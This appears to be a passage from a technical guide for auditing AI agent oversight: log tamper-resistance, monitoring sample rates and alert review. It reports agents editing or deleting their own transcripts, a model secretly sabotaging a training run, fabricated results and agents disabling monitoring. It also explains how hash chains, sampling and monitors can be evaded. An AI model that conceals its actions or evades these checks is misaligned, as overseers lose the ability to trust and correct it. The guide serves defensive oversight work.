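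A third record still won't help with a machine that none of the three covers. It is best to report the 92% as the log's coverage of traffic that could have reached the gateway, and to list the surfaces whose traffic could not.

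## Can the agent alter the log?

Finding a test action in the log shows that the action was recorded, but the entry can still be changed or deleted before a reviewer reads it. The agent itself may have the permissions to do this.

Agents usually work with somebody else's authority, because a program normally inherits the permissions of the account that starts it, without anyone deciding to grant them. If an engineer starts an agent from a laptop and the engineer's account can delete the files in a log folder, the agent probably can too. If the engineer has administrator rights, the agent may be able to stop the logging program. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers, which supply agents with extra tools, often run with broad access to the machine.

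An agent can also destroy records without meaning to hide anything. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space may delete a folder of old transcripts. The same restrictions prevent both accidental and deliberate deletion, so a reviewer can ask about the restrictions without first deciding whether to trust the model.

### Evidence that models conceal their actions

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that the agents expected the test's scorer to read the transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had apparently built no such check, so the expectation alone was enough to motivate them. A real monitor could give a misbehaving agent the same motive.

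Earlier evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents that AI companies use internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes one case at OpenAI in which an internal model ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer.

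The 44 cases don't establish a rate, and they wouldn't include any agent that successfully concealed its actions. METR judged that agents of that period couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company. That is reassuring only if something prompts the company to investigate, and METR expected the risk to grow.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the coding sessions in a collection called SWE-chat. This category covers more than changing logs, so the share of sessions with altered logs may be much smaller.

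A model can also hide an action by leaving it out of its own report. In a simulated AI lab described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined a training run, let it appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. An intact log would help a reviewer in both cases because they wouldn't have to rely on the model's honesty.

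In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (October 2026), METR argues that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. For a log, that would mean restricting who can change the logging software as strictly as who can change the company's login system.

### What the agent would need to control

The location of a log largely determines how hard it is to alter.

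| Arrangement | What the agent needs in order to change old entries unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Log in the agent's own workspace | The ability to edit files, which most coding agents already have |
| Log elsewhere on the same machine | Administrator rights, or control of the account that writes the log |
| Remote store that accepts new entries but refuses edits | The right to administer the store or shorten its retention period |
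| Remote store under separate accounts and keys | Control of a second account that the agent's own account can't use or reset |
| Any of these, with a checkpoint held by another party | Control of the other party's copy as well |

A checkpoint is a short fingerprint of the log at one moment. It lets a reviewer see that someone has changed or deleted entries, but it doesn't stop an agent from doing so. It also can't restore what was lost, so a firm needs a second copy of the log as well.

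Nian and colleagues rank logs by format. Their scale runs from unprotected logs, through append-only logs and logs whose entries are linked by cryptographic fingerprints, to signed logs. The scale is useful for comparing products, but even a signed log is easy to forge if the signing key is on the agent's machine and the agent has administrator rights, because the agent can then sign false entries. A reviewer should therefore record who controls the key as well as the log's format.

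Research designs often assume that the agent can't alter the log. Shah and Kathrotia put audit records in a store that the agent can't modify, and they exclude from their scope an operator who can rewrite it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) makes a similar assumption about the ledger in a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. The assumption is a reasonable way to limit a study, but a reviewer of a real company has to test it.

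Instructing an agent to leave the log alone is weak protection. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to rule on test cases. They allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. In a separate comparison, adding an operating-system sandbox while leaving the other controls unchanged cut the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. Neither test was about logs, but they suggest that a reviewer should put more trust in permissions enforced by the operating system than in a rule in the agent's prompt or in software that inspects its commands.

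### Hash chains and outside checkpoints

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one character of the text produces a very different hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

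Here eᵢ is the text of entry *i*, hᵢ is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The example below uses invented four-character hashes in place of real SHA-256 hashes, which are usually written as 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the client list | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Emailed the client list to an outside address | 7c1e | b240 |
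| 3 | Deleted a temporary folder | b240 | 19fa |

Suppose the agent changes entry 2 to "Read the client list again". The new text has a different hash, say 5d08, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b240. Anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch.

An agent that controls the whole file can repair the chain. It writes 5d08 into entry 3 and recalculates that entry's own hash, which becomes e677. The chain is consistent again, and nothing in the file shows that entry 2 ever described an email. Repairing even a very long chain takes little time, because computing a hash is quick. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots that run on language models, notes that a chain alone doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain.

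Now suppose an auditor received a checkpoint at 10:00 containing "3 entries, last hash 19fa". The agent can still rewrite the file, but the new chain ends in e677, and the agent can't find a false history that ends in 19fa. The auditor can also use the number of entries to tell if someone has cut the log short.

The checkpoint protects only entries that existed when the auditor received it. If an agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, hourly checkpoints leave up to 1,200 recent entries open to rewriting. A ten-minute job could start and finish between two checkpoints. *AuthGuard-R* suggests sending a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk settings and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

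Several designs, including *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), store checkpoints on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* explains that an outside holder matters because a reviewer still has to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log. A firm could get much of the benefit without a blockchain by emailing the latest hash to its customer's auditor every hour. The hash reveals practically nothing about the entries, so confidentiality is rarely a good reason to refuse.

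Nobody can create a checkpoint for a date that has passed. *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a LessWrong post about the July incident, says nobody can now verify that the transcripts given to outside investigators were complete and unaltered. It recommends chained records signed with a key that the agent doesn't hold. The investigators did lack this kind of evidence, but the post goes too far in saying that they couldn't verify anything. METR could compare the transcripts with a separate copy of the message board, and the two mostly agreed.

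### Erasing old keys

A firm can also protect old entries by authenticating each entry with a new key. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey describe the method in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The logging machine uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each entry, and nobody can produce a valid tag without that key. After each entry, the machine hashes the key to get the next one, then erases the old key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy of the first key, from which it can derive all the others and check every tag.

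Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine just before it writes entry 500. The intruder can use key 500 to forge that entry and all later ones. Forging entry 499 would require key 499, which the machine has erased. The intruder can't calculate key 499 from key 500, because a hash function is practical to calculate in only one direction. The intruder can still delete entries from the end of the log, so the reviewer needs an outside count of entries to detect that.

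The method works better against an intruder who breaks in late than against an agent that has administrator rights from the start of its session. Such an agent may be able to read the current key before the machine records its first action, in which case the method protects only earlier sessions. The method also requires deleting old keys from backups and saved copies of the machine's memory. Whoever holds the first key can forge any entry, so that person or team shouldn't also be able to write to the log.

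### Short proofs for long logs

Checking an entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint requires every later entry up to that checkpoint. This is slow for a large log, and the firm may not want to hand over so much client data. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed the problem with a version of a Merkle tree in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

In a log with four entries, the tree first hashes each entry, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

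h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

R₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The final hash, R₄, is the root, which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the firm gives the reviewer that entry together with h₄ and h₁₂. The reviewer hashes the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals R₄, the entry was in the log when the checkpoint was made. The reviewer can check this without seeing the other three entries.

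A proof of inclusion needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and only 20 for a log of 1,048,576, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the log's hash tree can hold.

A proof of consistency shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the log now has six entries, with the root

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ h₅₆),

where h₅₆ is the hash of h₅ and h₆ together. The firm supplies h₅₆. The reviewer combines it with the R₄ from the old checkpoint and compares the result with R₆. A match means that the first four entries are still the same.

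These proofs work only if the reviewer got the roots independently. Otherwise, a firm could keep two versions of the log and give different reviewers proofs from different versions. Reviewers would notice the mismatch if they compared their checkpoints for the same hour.

### Valid hashes on false records

None of these methods can detect an action that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which combines hash chains with Merkle trees and blockchain checkpoints, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The harness can also write a false entry, and the hash will then show only that the entry has not changed since it was written.

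Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a coding tool that runs a language model. They gave aider a hash chain over its own record, then modified the tool to write false records while it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

The researchers compared the record with a ledger kept outside the harness, as in their other tests. A separate process logged every request to the model and every reply, plus the programs that started and the files that changed. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped the latest entry. The researchers also gave the records, without the ledger, to two language models and asked whether each record was a faithful account of the run.

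| Check | Missing replies detected | Added sentences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that aider computed | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Ledger outside the harness | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 reading the record | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro reading the record | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The hash chain was valid because Aider calculated each hash from the false text and nobody changed that text later. More runs would give the same result.

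The models' scores overstate how well they did, because both models also called honest records unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 5 of 13 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 11 of 14. Neither could reliably tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude Sonnet 5 recognized the added sentences when asked directly about faithfulness, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A monitor that looks for harmful actions might likewise accept a false record if nobody has told it to question the record.

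The outside ledger's perfect score comes from 28 short runs of one harness, with only two kinds of false record. If the ledger missed 10% of such cases, it would still have about a 1 in 19 chance of catching all 28. The researchers later gave another model the matching rules and the ledger and asked it to write false entries that the comparison would miss. Of 100 attempts, 35 got past the original rules, all through the same gap. The researchers closed that gap with a one-line change after the first 50 attempts. The revised rules caught all of the next 50, but they also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

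In this experiment the researchers changed the harness, and no agent did so on its own. But an agent that could edit the harness's code could make the same changes. A reviewer should therefore check the permissions on the harness's program files as well as those on the log.

Few agent frameworks offer even basic protection against altering the log. Of the sixteen that Dai and colleagues audited, thirteen kept no record designed for an outsider to check. In the other three, the framework's own software wrote an append-only log, and one of these added a checksum. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another vendor gave the same classification for fifteen of the sixteen.

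### Delays, storage and lost entries

Speed is rarely a good reason to do without a tamper-evident log. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action in advance and made a tamper-evident record of it. At that rate, 1,000 tool calls would take about eight seconds longer. The median doesn't show the longest delays, which could matter for a service that handles many agents at once.

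Waiting for an outside party to confirm each checkpoint could add more delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* aims to keep the delay under a millisecond per event by sending its checkpoints in the background. The agent can therefore continue before the outside party has received the checkpoint, so a reviewer should ask how far behind the checkpoints can fall.

A second record also takes up storage space. In Dai and colleagues' later runs, the outside ledger needed to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it held 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

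Lost entries are a more serious problem than delay. In Jing's study, several processes wrote to the same append-only ledger at once, and nobody tampered with it. With two writers, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared, and with eight, 31.32% did. There were also 12 damaged lines, which a program reading the ledger would skip without warning unless it counted them separately.

These rates apply to one researcher's implementation, which stored the ledger as a text file. A database that queues its writes should do much better. But the result shows that an "append-only" rule restricts changes to existing entries without guaranteeing that new ones are recorded. A hash chain may not reveal the loss, because the remaining entries still match if an entry disappears before the software adds it to the chain. If two processes link new entries to the same previous one, the chain splits, and a reviewer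 could mistake that for tampering.

A reviewer can test for lost entries by having several agents write numbered entries at the same time and counting how many arrive. The number of agents should match the busiest hour in the period under review. If eight agents each wrote 1,000 entries, a loss rate like Jing's would leave about 5,500 of the 8,000.

The ledger in Jing's study also took longer to search as it grew. At 50,000 lines, a search took 164 or 676 milliseconds, depending on its direction. If a control must search the ledger before every action, the operator may be tempted to delete old entries to keep the agents fast. The reviewer should ask whether anyone has done this and what happened to the entries.

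### Checking permissions and attempting a deletion

The reviewer should first find out which accounts can change the log, beginning with the ones that agents use. Four permissions need separate answers:

- **Writing.** An agent that can't delete entries may still be able to add false ones. Ideally, only the logging service can write. Dai and colleagues gave each of the two programs that wrote their ledger and their copy of the record its own database account.
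- **Deleting.** This includes shortening the retention period, which makes the system delete old entries by itself.
- **Stopping.** An agent may be able to switch off recording or monitoring without touching any existing entry. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR found two settings at OpenAI that could turn off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim.
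- **Granting.** An account with none of these permissions may be able to give them to itself, or to reset the password of an account that has them.

The reviewer needs to know where each key is stored and which programs can use it. Some firms keep signing keys in a dedicated hardware device so that nobody can copy them, but the device may still sign a false entry if the agent's account can request signatures.

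Settings pages and design documents can answer most of these questions on paper, but an actual attempt is better evidence. Jing found four defects in the system under study, and all four came to light through tests rather than reviews of the design. The reviewer can arrange a supervised deletion attempt with the log's owner:

1. Create a few marked entries for the test, and keep a copy of them elsewhere. Use a separate test log if it has exactly the same permissions as the real one.
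2. Start an ordinary agent session, with the account, workspace and network access that agents normally have.
3. From that session, try to edit one marked entry, delete another, shorten the retention period and stop the logging. Someone with authority over the system should be ready to restore it.
4. Repeat the deletion from an administrator's account that should succeed. This confirms that the first attempt failed because of its permissions, and not because of a typing error or a broken connection.
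5. Check whether the entries are still there, whether the log recorded the refused attempts, and whether an alert reached a person.

The staff who receive alerts shouldn't know when the test will happen.

| Result of the agent's attempt | Alert reached a person | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | The control worked for this account and route | An agent could keep looking for another way without anyone noticing |
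| Succeeded | The log can be altered, but staff may be able to restore it from a copy | Existing entries need support from earlier checkpoints or an independent record |

A refused attempt to alter the log shows only that the agent lacked permission on the day of the test. The agents in the July incident gained administrator access after their runs had started. The reviewer should therefore repeat the attempt from other accounts whose credentials an agent could find in its workspace, and again whenever the firm changes what its agents can access.

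## What does a sampling rate guarantee?

Even if an agent can't alter its log, a monitor may examine only part of it. Companies describe that part with a sampling rate, but the term can refer to three different percentages:

- the share of events or sessions that the system stores
- the share of stored sessions that a monitor scans
- the share of scanned sessions that a person reads

Suppose a firm runs 1 million agent sessions in a month. It stores 20% of them, a monitor scans half of those, and people read one in a thousand of the scanned sessions. The firm could truthfully give its sampling rate as 20%, 50% or 0.1%. The monitor scans 10% of all sessions, and people read 0.01% of all sessions, or 100.

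Skipping a session at the storage stage does the most lasting damage because the firm can't go back to it later. A firm can still return to sessions it stored but didn't scan, as Anthropic did with its contractor chats.

### Sampling at the start or the end of a session

Many sampling methods come from tools that trace requests through large software systems. A trace records one request as a set of spans, one for each operation. For an agent, a trace might cover one session, with a span for each tool call. *Sampling*, a guide from the open-source tracing project OpenTelemetry, uses "sampled" to describe data that the system processes and exports.

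Head sampling decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace. The software usually decides from the trace's ID and a target percentage, so it keeps whole traces at a steady rate, such as 5%. The method is simple and efficient, but it can't favor sessions in which something goes wrong, because it decides before that happens. OpenTelemetry's tools never create the unsampled spans, according to the monitoring vendor Honeycomb, so nobody can recover them later.

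Sub-agents may inherit their parent's sampling decision. OpenSearch's *Sampling Strategies* recommends, for most deployments, a sampler that drops any work started under an unsampled parent. This prevents traces with missing pieces. But if the sampler skips a parent agent that starts 50 sub-agents, none of the 51 will appear in the traces.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after the system has seen all or most of it. The operator can set rules that keep every trace containing an error, or a larger share of traces from a newly deployed service. Operators often write these rules to find faults. If an email goes to the wrong client quickly and without a technical error, its trace looks like healthy traffic, so the sampler may drop it.

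A tail sampler also has to hold a lot of data while it waits. OpenTelemetry warns that this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines, and that an overloaded sampler may switch to a simpler method. A firm's special rules could therefore stop applying during its busiest hour. Agents that run for days make this harder, since their sessions may have no end to wait for.

For a reviewer, the best arrangement is to store every session and sample only when choosing what to scan. OpenTelemetry mentions low-cost storage as a place for data that the sampler doesn't select.

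### The chance of catching a bad session

Let *p* be the share of all sessions that a monitor scans, and *r* its recall, the share of truly bad sessions that it flags when it scans them. The monitor catches a given bad session with probability *pr* and misses it with probability 1 − *pr*. If there are *k* bad sessions and the outcomes are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − pr)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

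1 − (1 − pr)ᵏ.

| Bad sessions | 1% scanned, perfect recall | 10% scanned, perfect recall | 10% scanned, recall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 57% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to rud.is, a model acted on its own against real targets on the internet in ten of those runs. A monitor that scanned each run with a probability of 1% would have had about a 10% chance of scanning at least one of those ten.

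Sampling works well against repeated misconduct. If a model fakes test results in hundreds of sessions, even a modest sample will almost certainly include some of them, and the developer can then look for the cause. At a 10% sampling rate and a recall of 0.8, the first session the monitor flags will on average be the twelfth or thirteenth bad one. That delay may be acceptable for faked test results that people can correct later.

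Sampling is not acceptable if one session is enough to destroy a company's backups or leak its clients' data. The chance of detecting a single bad session is *pr*, the sampling rate multiplied by the chance that the monitor catches a bad session it scans. This can't exceed the sampling rate, however good the monitor is. A firm that scans 10% of sessions will miss such an act at least nine times out of ten. Even a successful detection may come too late if the monitor runs after the session.

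### What a clean sample leaves open

OpenTelemetry notes that in busy systems a sample of 1% or less can represent the other 99% very accurately. This is true of common events but not of very rare ones. If 5% of 10 million sessions end in an error, a 1% random sample will normally estimate that share to within about 0.14 percentage points. But if only ten of those sessions are bad, the same sample has about a 90% chance of missing all of them.

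When a random sample of n sessions contains no bad ones, the rule of three gives about 3/n as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bad sessions. If a reviewer draws 3,000 sessions at random from 10 million and finds nothing wrong, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The sample is therefore compatible with up to about 10,000 bad sessions.

That limit holds only if the reviewer would have recognized every bad session in the sample. If a monitor with a recall of 0.8 checked the sample, the limit rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 sessions.

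Ruling out a small number of bad sessions takes a very large sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of ten bad sessions, the reviewer would need to scan about 26% of all sessions, or 2.6 million.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each bad session as an independent draw. If the sampler follows the parent's decision, a parent's 50 sub-agents are all kept or dropped together, so at a 10% rate the chance of keeping any of them is 10%. With 50 independent sessions, the chance of keeping at least one would be 99.5%.

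A monitor's mistakes can also be linked. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of misconduct, and the monitor always detects four of them and never detects the fifth. Its recall is still 0.8. If all ten bad sessions are of the same kind, the chance of catching at least one at a 10% sampling rate falls from 57% to 52%. That chance can't rise above 80%, however many bad sessions there are.

Several of the Claude agents that shared a notebook held back effort in the same way. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, the researchers saw mainly scores, summaries and the datasets the agents produced. If a monitor can't recognize withheld effort in that material, scanning every agent's output is no more likely to detect it than scanning one agent's.

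An agent, or a person misusing one, may also spread harm over several sessions that each look innocent. Rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several attacks made through customers' compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. If a monitor must see three particular sessions together to recognize the harm, a 10% random sample of sessions will include all three only 0.1% of the time. Randomly selecting 10% of accounts and scanning every session in each raises the chance to 10% if all three sessions belong to one account.

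The formula also assumes that the monitor samples bad sessions at the same rate as others. An agent may behave worse where it expects no check, and the sample will then contain too few of its bad sessions. Head sampling adds to this risk because it decides whether to sample a session before the agent acts, and an agent that could read the decision could behave well only in sampled sessions. If the firm stores every session, a reviewer can test for this by scanning a random set of those the sampler skipped. A higher share of bad sessions there than in the original sample would be a warning sign.

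### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

Suppose a firm can only scan 2,000 of its 100,000 weekly sessions. The 100,000 consist of 90,000 sessions with its standard coding tool, 9,000 research jobs and 1,000 sessions of work on sensitive computing clusters.

A simple random sample gives every session the same 2% chance of being selected. It is easy to check and doesn't depend on a theory about where harm occurs, but it will include only about 20 sessions from the sensitive clusters.

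Stratified sampling divides the sessions into groups and draws a fixed number at random from each. The firm might scan 1,000 sessions from the standard tool, 500 research jobs and 500 sessions from the sensitive clusters. The chance that a perfect monitor would catch at least one of ten bad sessions would depend heavily on which groups they were in.

| Where the ten bad sessions occur | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
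|---|---|---|
| Sensitive clusters | 18% | 99.9% |
| Standard coding tool | 18% | 11% |

This is a good trade if the worst harm can happen only on the sensitive clusters. A firm can also stratify to sample new models at a higher rate for their first weeks. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI that found a monitor may keep judging a new model by the old one's behavior until someone updates the monitor's rules.

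Risk-weighted sampling gives each session its own chance of selection, based on signs of danger such as access to passwords. The simplest version uses a quick automatic score to pick out the most suspicious sessions. Suppose the firm spends 1,500 of its 2,000 scans on the highest-scoring sessions and draws the other 500 at random from the rest. If the ten bad sessions are all among the 1,500, the monitor will scan every one of them. If none are, the random scans still have about a 5% chance of including at least one.

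A 5% chance is small, but the random share also measures what the score misses. Suppose the high-scoring sessions contain 40 bad ones and the 500 random sessions contain five. Five in 500 is 1%, which suggests about 1,000 bad sessions among the 98,500 that the score passed over, with a 95% interval of roughly 300 to 2,300. The score would then be missing most of the bad sessions. Without the random share, the firm would know only about the 40 and might think the score worked well.

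Because the sampling rates differ, a reviewer should also weight the results before combining them. Each bad session found in the sensitive clusters, where the firm scans half of the sessions, represents about two, while each one found in the standard tool, where it scans one in 90, represents about 90. The unweighted percentage of bad sessions in the combined sample would therefore be misleading. Weighting cannot correct for a group that has no chance of being selected.

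### Rates that developers have disclosed

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives separate sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic, and rud.is lists these rates. The last column of the table applies the formula to ten independent bad items in each row, without accounting for whether the monitor would recognize them. "Extended thinking" is reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

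| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scanned | Chance of scanning at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All | 100% |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 40% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% |
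| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 0.2% |

The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%, according to rud.is. A low average rate can be sensible when most traffic is harmless, but here Anthropic scanned very little of the group that contained the riskiest work.

These rates apply to single outputs or tool calls, so a long session has more than one chance of being sampled. If a session contains 50 tool calls and the monitor samples each one independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance that it scans at least one is about 10%. The prompt usually contains the earlier conversation, so one sample late in the session can reveal much of what came before. This probably explains why roughly half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the monitor that reads prompts, although that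 monitor's highest sampling rate is 25%.

Anthropic said in its February report that it was not monitoring the use of Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers who work on accredited networks.

OpenAI scans 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, so sampling barely lowers the chance of catching a single bad session there, which is close to the monitor's recall. According to CNA, METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from agents running inside OpenAI on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. Both figures can be right, because they cover different traffic at different times. By METR's estimate, 6% to 25% of the agents' traffic could not be scanned, and some of the eligible traffic may not have been scanned either. The estimate may be out of date. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*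 reports that the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during their visit.

People read far fewer sessions than monitors scan. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of coding sessions, so at most about one session in 10,000 went to staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, so there were no alerts at that level to add.

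Anthropic's published figures are weekly counts. In February, a researcher read about 20 transcripts a week, which is 0.2% of the monitor's weekly positives if all 20 were positives. In June, Help Net Security reported that people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. The August report puts manual review at about 50 sessions a week. A summary can cover many sessions, but its reader relies on the model that wrote it. Anthropic's February appendix on monitoring doesn't give the total number of sessions, so these counts can't show what share of all agent activity a person read.

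Employees also see some commands before they run, because Claude Code normally asks them to approve any command that isn't on their allowed list. Anthropic described this check as weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Users rarely find anything malicious, so they pay little attention, and most let the tool approve code changes and simple commands automatically. A reviewer shouldn't count these approvals as sessions a person has read.

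Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitored their internal agents for its Frontier Risk Report. The executive summary doesn't state what share of agent activity no person reviewed at any of the four companies. Unreviewed activity is central to the risk the report examines, a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly could have started a small one. The companies may have had figures that the summary omits, since METR let them withhold information and tried not to invite comparisons between them.

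### What to ask for

A reviewer who wants to rely on a sampling rate should request four things:

- **The sampling code and its settings** for every date in the period. They show whether the software selects sessions, outputs or tool calls, whether it decides before or after the agent acts, and what it does when overloaded.
- **The custody of the random seed**, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Anyone who knows the seed may be able to predict which sessions the monitor will scan.
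- **The exclusions**, including surfaces, employees and customers with no chance of selection, with the reason for each.
- **The rates by surface**, with the number of sessions that the system ran, stored and scanned, and the number that people read.

Some samplers use the session's ID as the random number, so whoever assigns the IDs can influence the selection. The team that runs the agents should therefore control neither the IDs nor the seed. If the firm stores every session, it can give the reviewer a checkpoint of the complete log before the reviewer supplies a random number that determines the sample. Nobody could then have known the sample while the agents were working, and anyone with the number can repeat the selection.

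The reviewer should also compare the number of stored results with the intended rate. If the monitor is set to scan 10% of 100,000 sessions, it should have stored results for about 10,000, and chance alone will rarely change that by more than 200. If there are only 9,200, the monitor has probably failed on some sessions or the settings have changed. The reviewer should repeat the comparison for each surface, because the total can look right even when a small surface has no results.

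## Does anyone read the flagged events and act on them?

Unless a monitor can block an action itself, its flags have no effect until someone reads them. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor flags 0.5% of them, or 5,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reading them all takes about 833 hours, which is a day's work for about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Flags arrive at weekends too, so the company would need about 146 readers who each work five days a week.

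Ten minutes may be too optimistic. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts in *security operations centres*, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks, need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. Agent sessions can take longer to understand. Anthropic reports that when Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read only a summary or an excerpt of such a run.

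Most flags will also be false alarms, even with a good monitor. Suppose 100 of the million sessions are bad, and the monitor flags 80 of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. Readers then receive about 5,080 flags, of which 1.6% are real.

### What security operations centres have measured

Security teams have struggled for decades to find real attacks among false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. It also cites a study of one working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them corresponded to true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that failed, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst could read 48 a day and would come across a true attack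 about once in 208 working days, which is too rarely for most people to stay attentive.

Other centres may receive far fewer alerts. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day, but also cites reports of well over ten thousand and notes that no standard benchmark exists.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of detection rules, used alerts from clients of a working security operations centre. One client, a large educational institution, had over 28 million alerts, and another, a medium-sized IT company, had almost 500,000. The study counted an alert as a true positive if the investigation led to an incident report, so an attack that analysts dismissed by mistake would count as a false alarm. False-alarm rates based on analysts' decisions therefore can't show how many attacks the analysts overlooked.

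Experience with earlier alerts often doesn't help analysts with new ones. *SherAgent* found that over half of a random sample of 596 alerts had no precedent that analysts could use.

There are few good measurements of how many alerts nobody examines, and vendors' surveys often rely on respondents' estimates. A reviewer can calculate the figure for one company from its queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. If the company with 5,000 flags a day has 80 readers on each shift, they can close 3,840 a day. After 30 days, 34,800 of 150,000 flags still have no decision, a rate of 23%. A new flag then waits about nine days if the readers take the oldest first, and if they take the newest first, they may never open some of the oldest.

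### How teams shrink the queue

A team can raise the score at which the monitor flags a session. If that cuts the flags from 5,000 to 500 a day, about ten people can read them all. The company can then truthfully say that people review every flag, but the monitor might now flag only 50 of 100 bad sessions, down from 80. A reviewer should ask for every change to the threshold during the period and the monitor's recall at each setting.

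When there are few alerts, staff can easily read them all. At ten minutes each, one person could read OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from a five-month period in about 21 working days, so it is entirely plausible that staff read every one. It is harder to establish what the monitor did not flag.

Exceptions can also cause a team to miss events. A team that gets too many false alarms from one source can tell the monitor to ignore it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* contrasts this with sorting alerts after they arrive, because an exception changes the rule permanently. For example, a team might exclude file deletions on a test cluster and forget the exception when colleagues start keeping real data there. The monitor won't flag those deletions, so they won't appear among the unread flags. The reviewer can ask for a list of exceptions with their owners and dates, then have the team rerun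 the monitor on a past week without the exceptions.

Many companies use another model to sort the flags. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before human response. Large developers probably can't avoid this, but "reviewed" may then mean reviewed only by a model.

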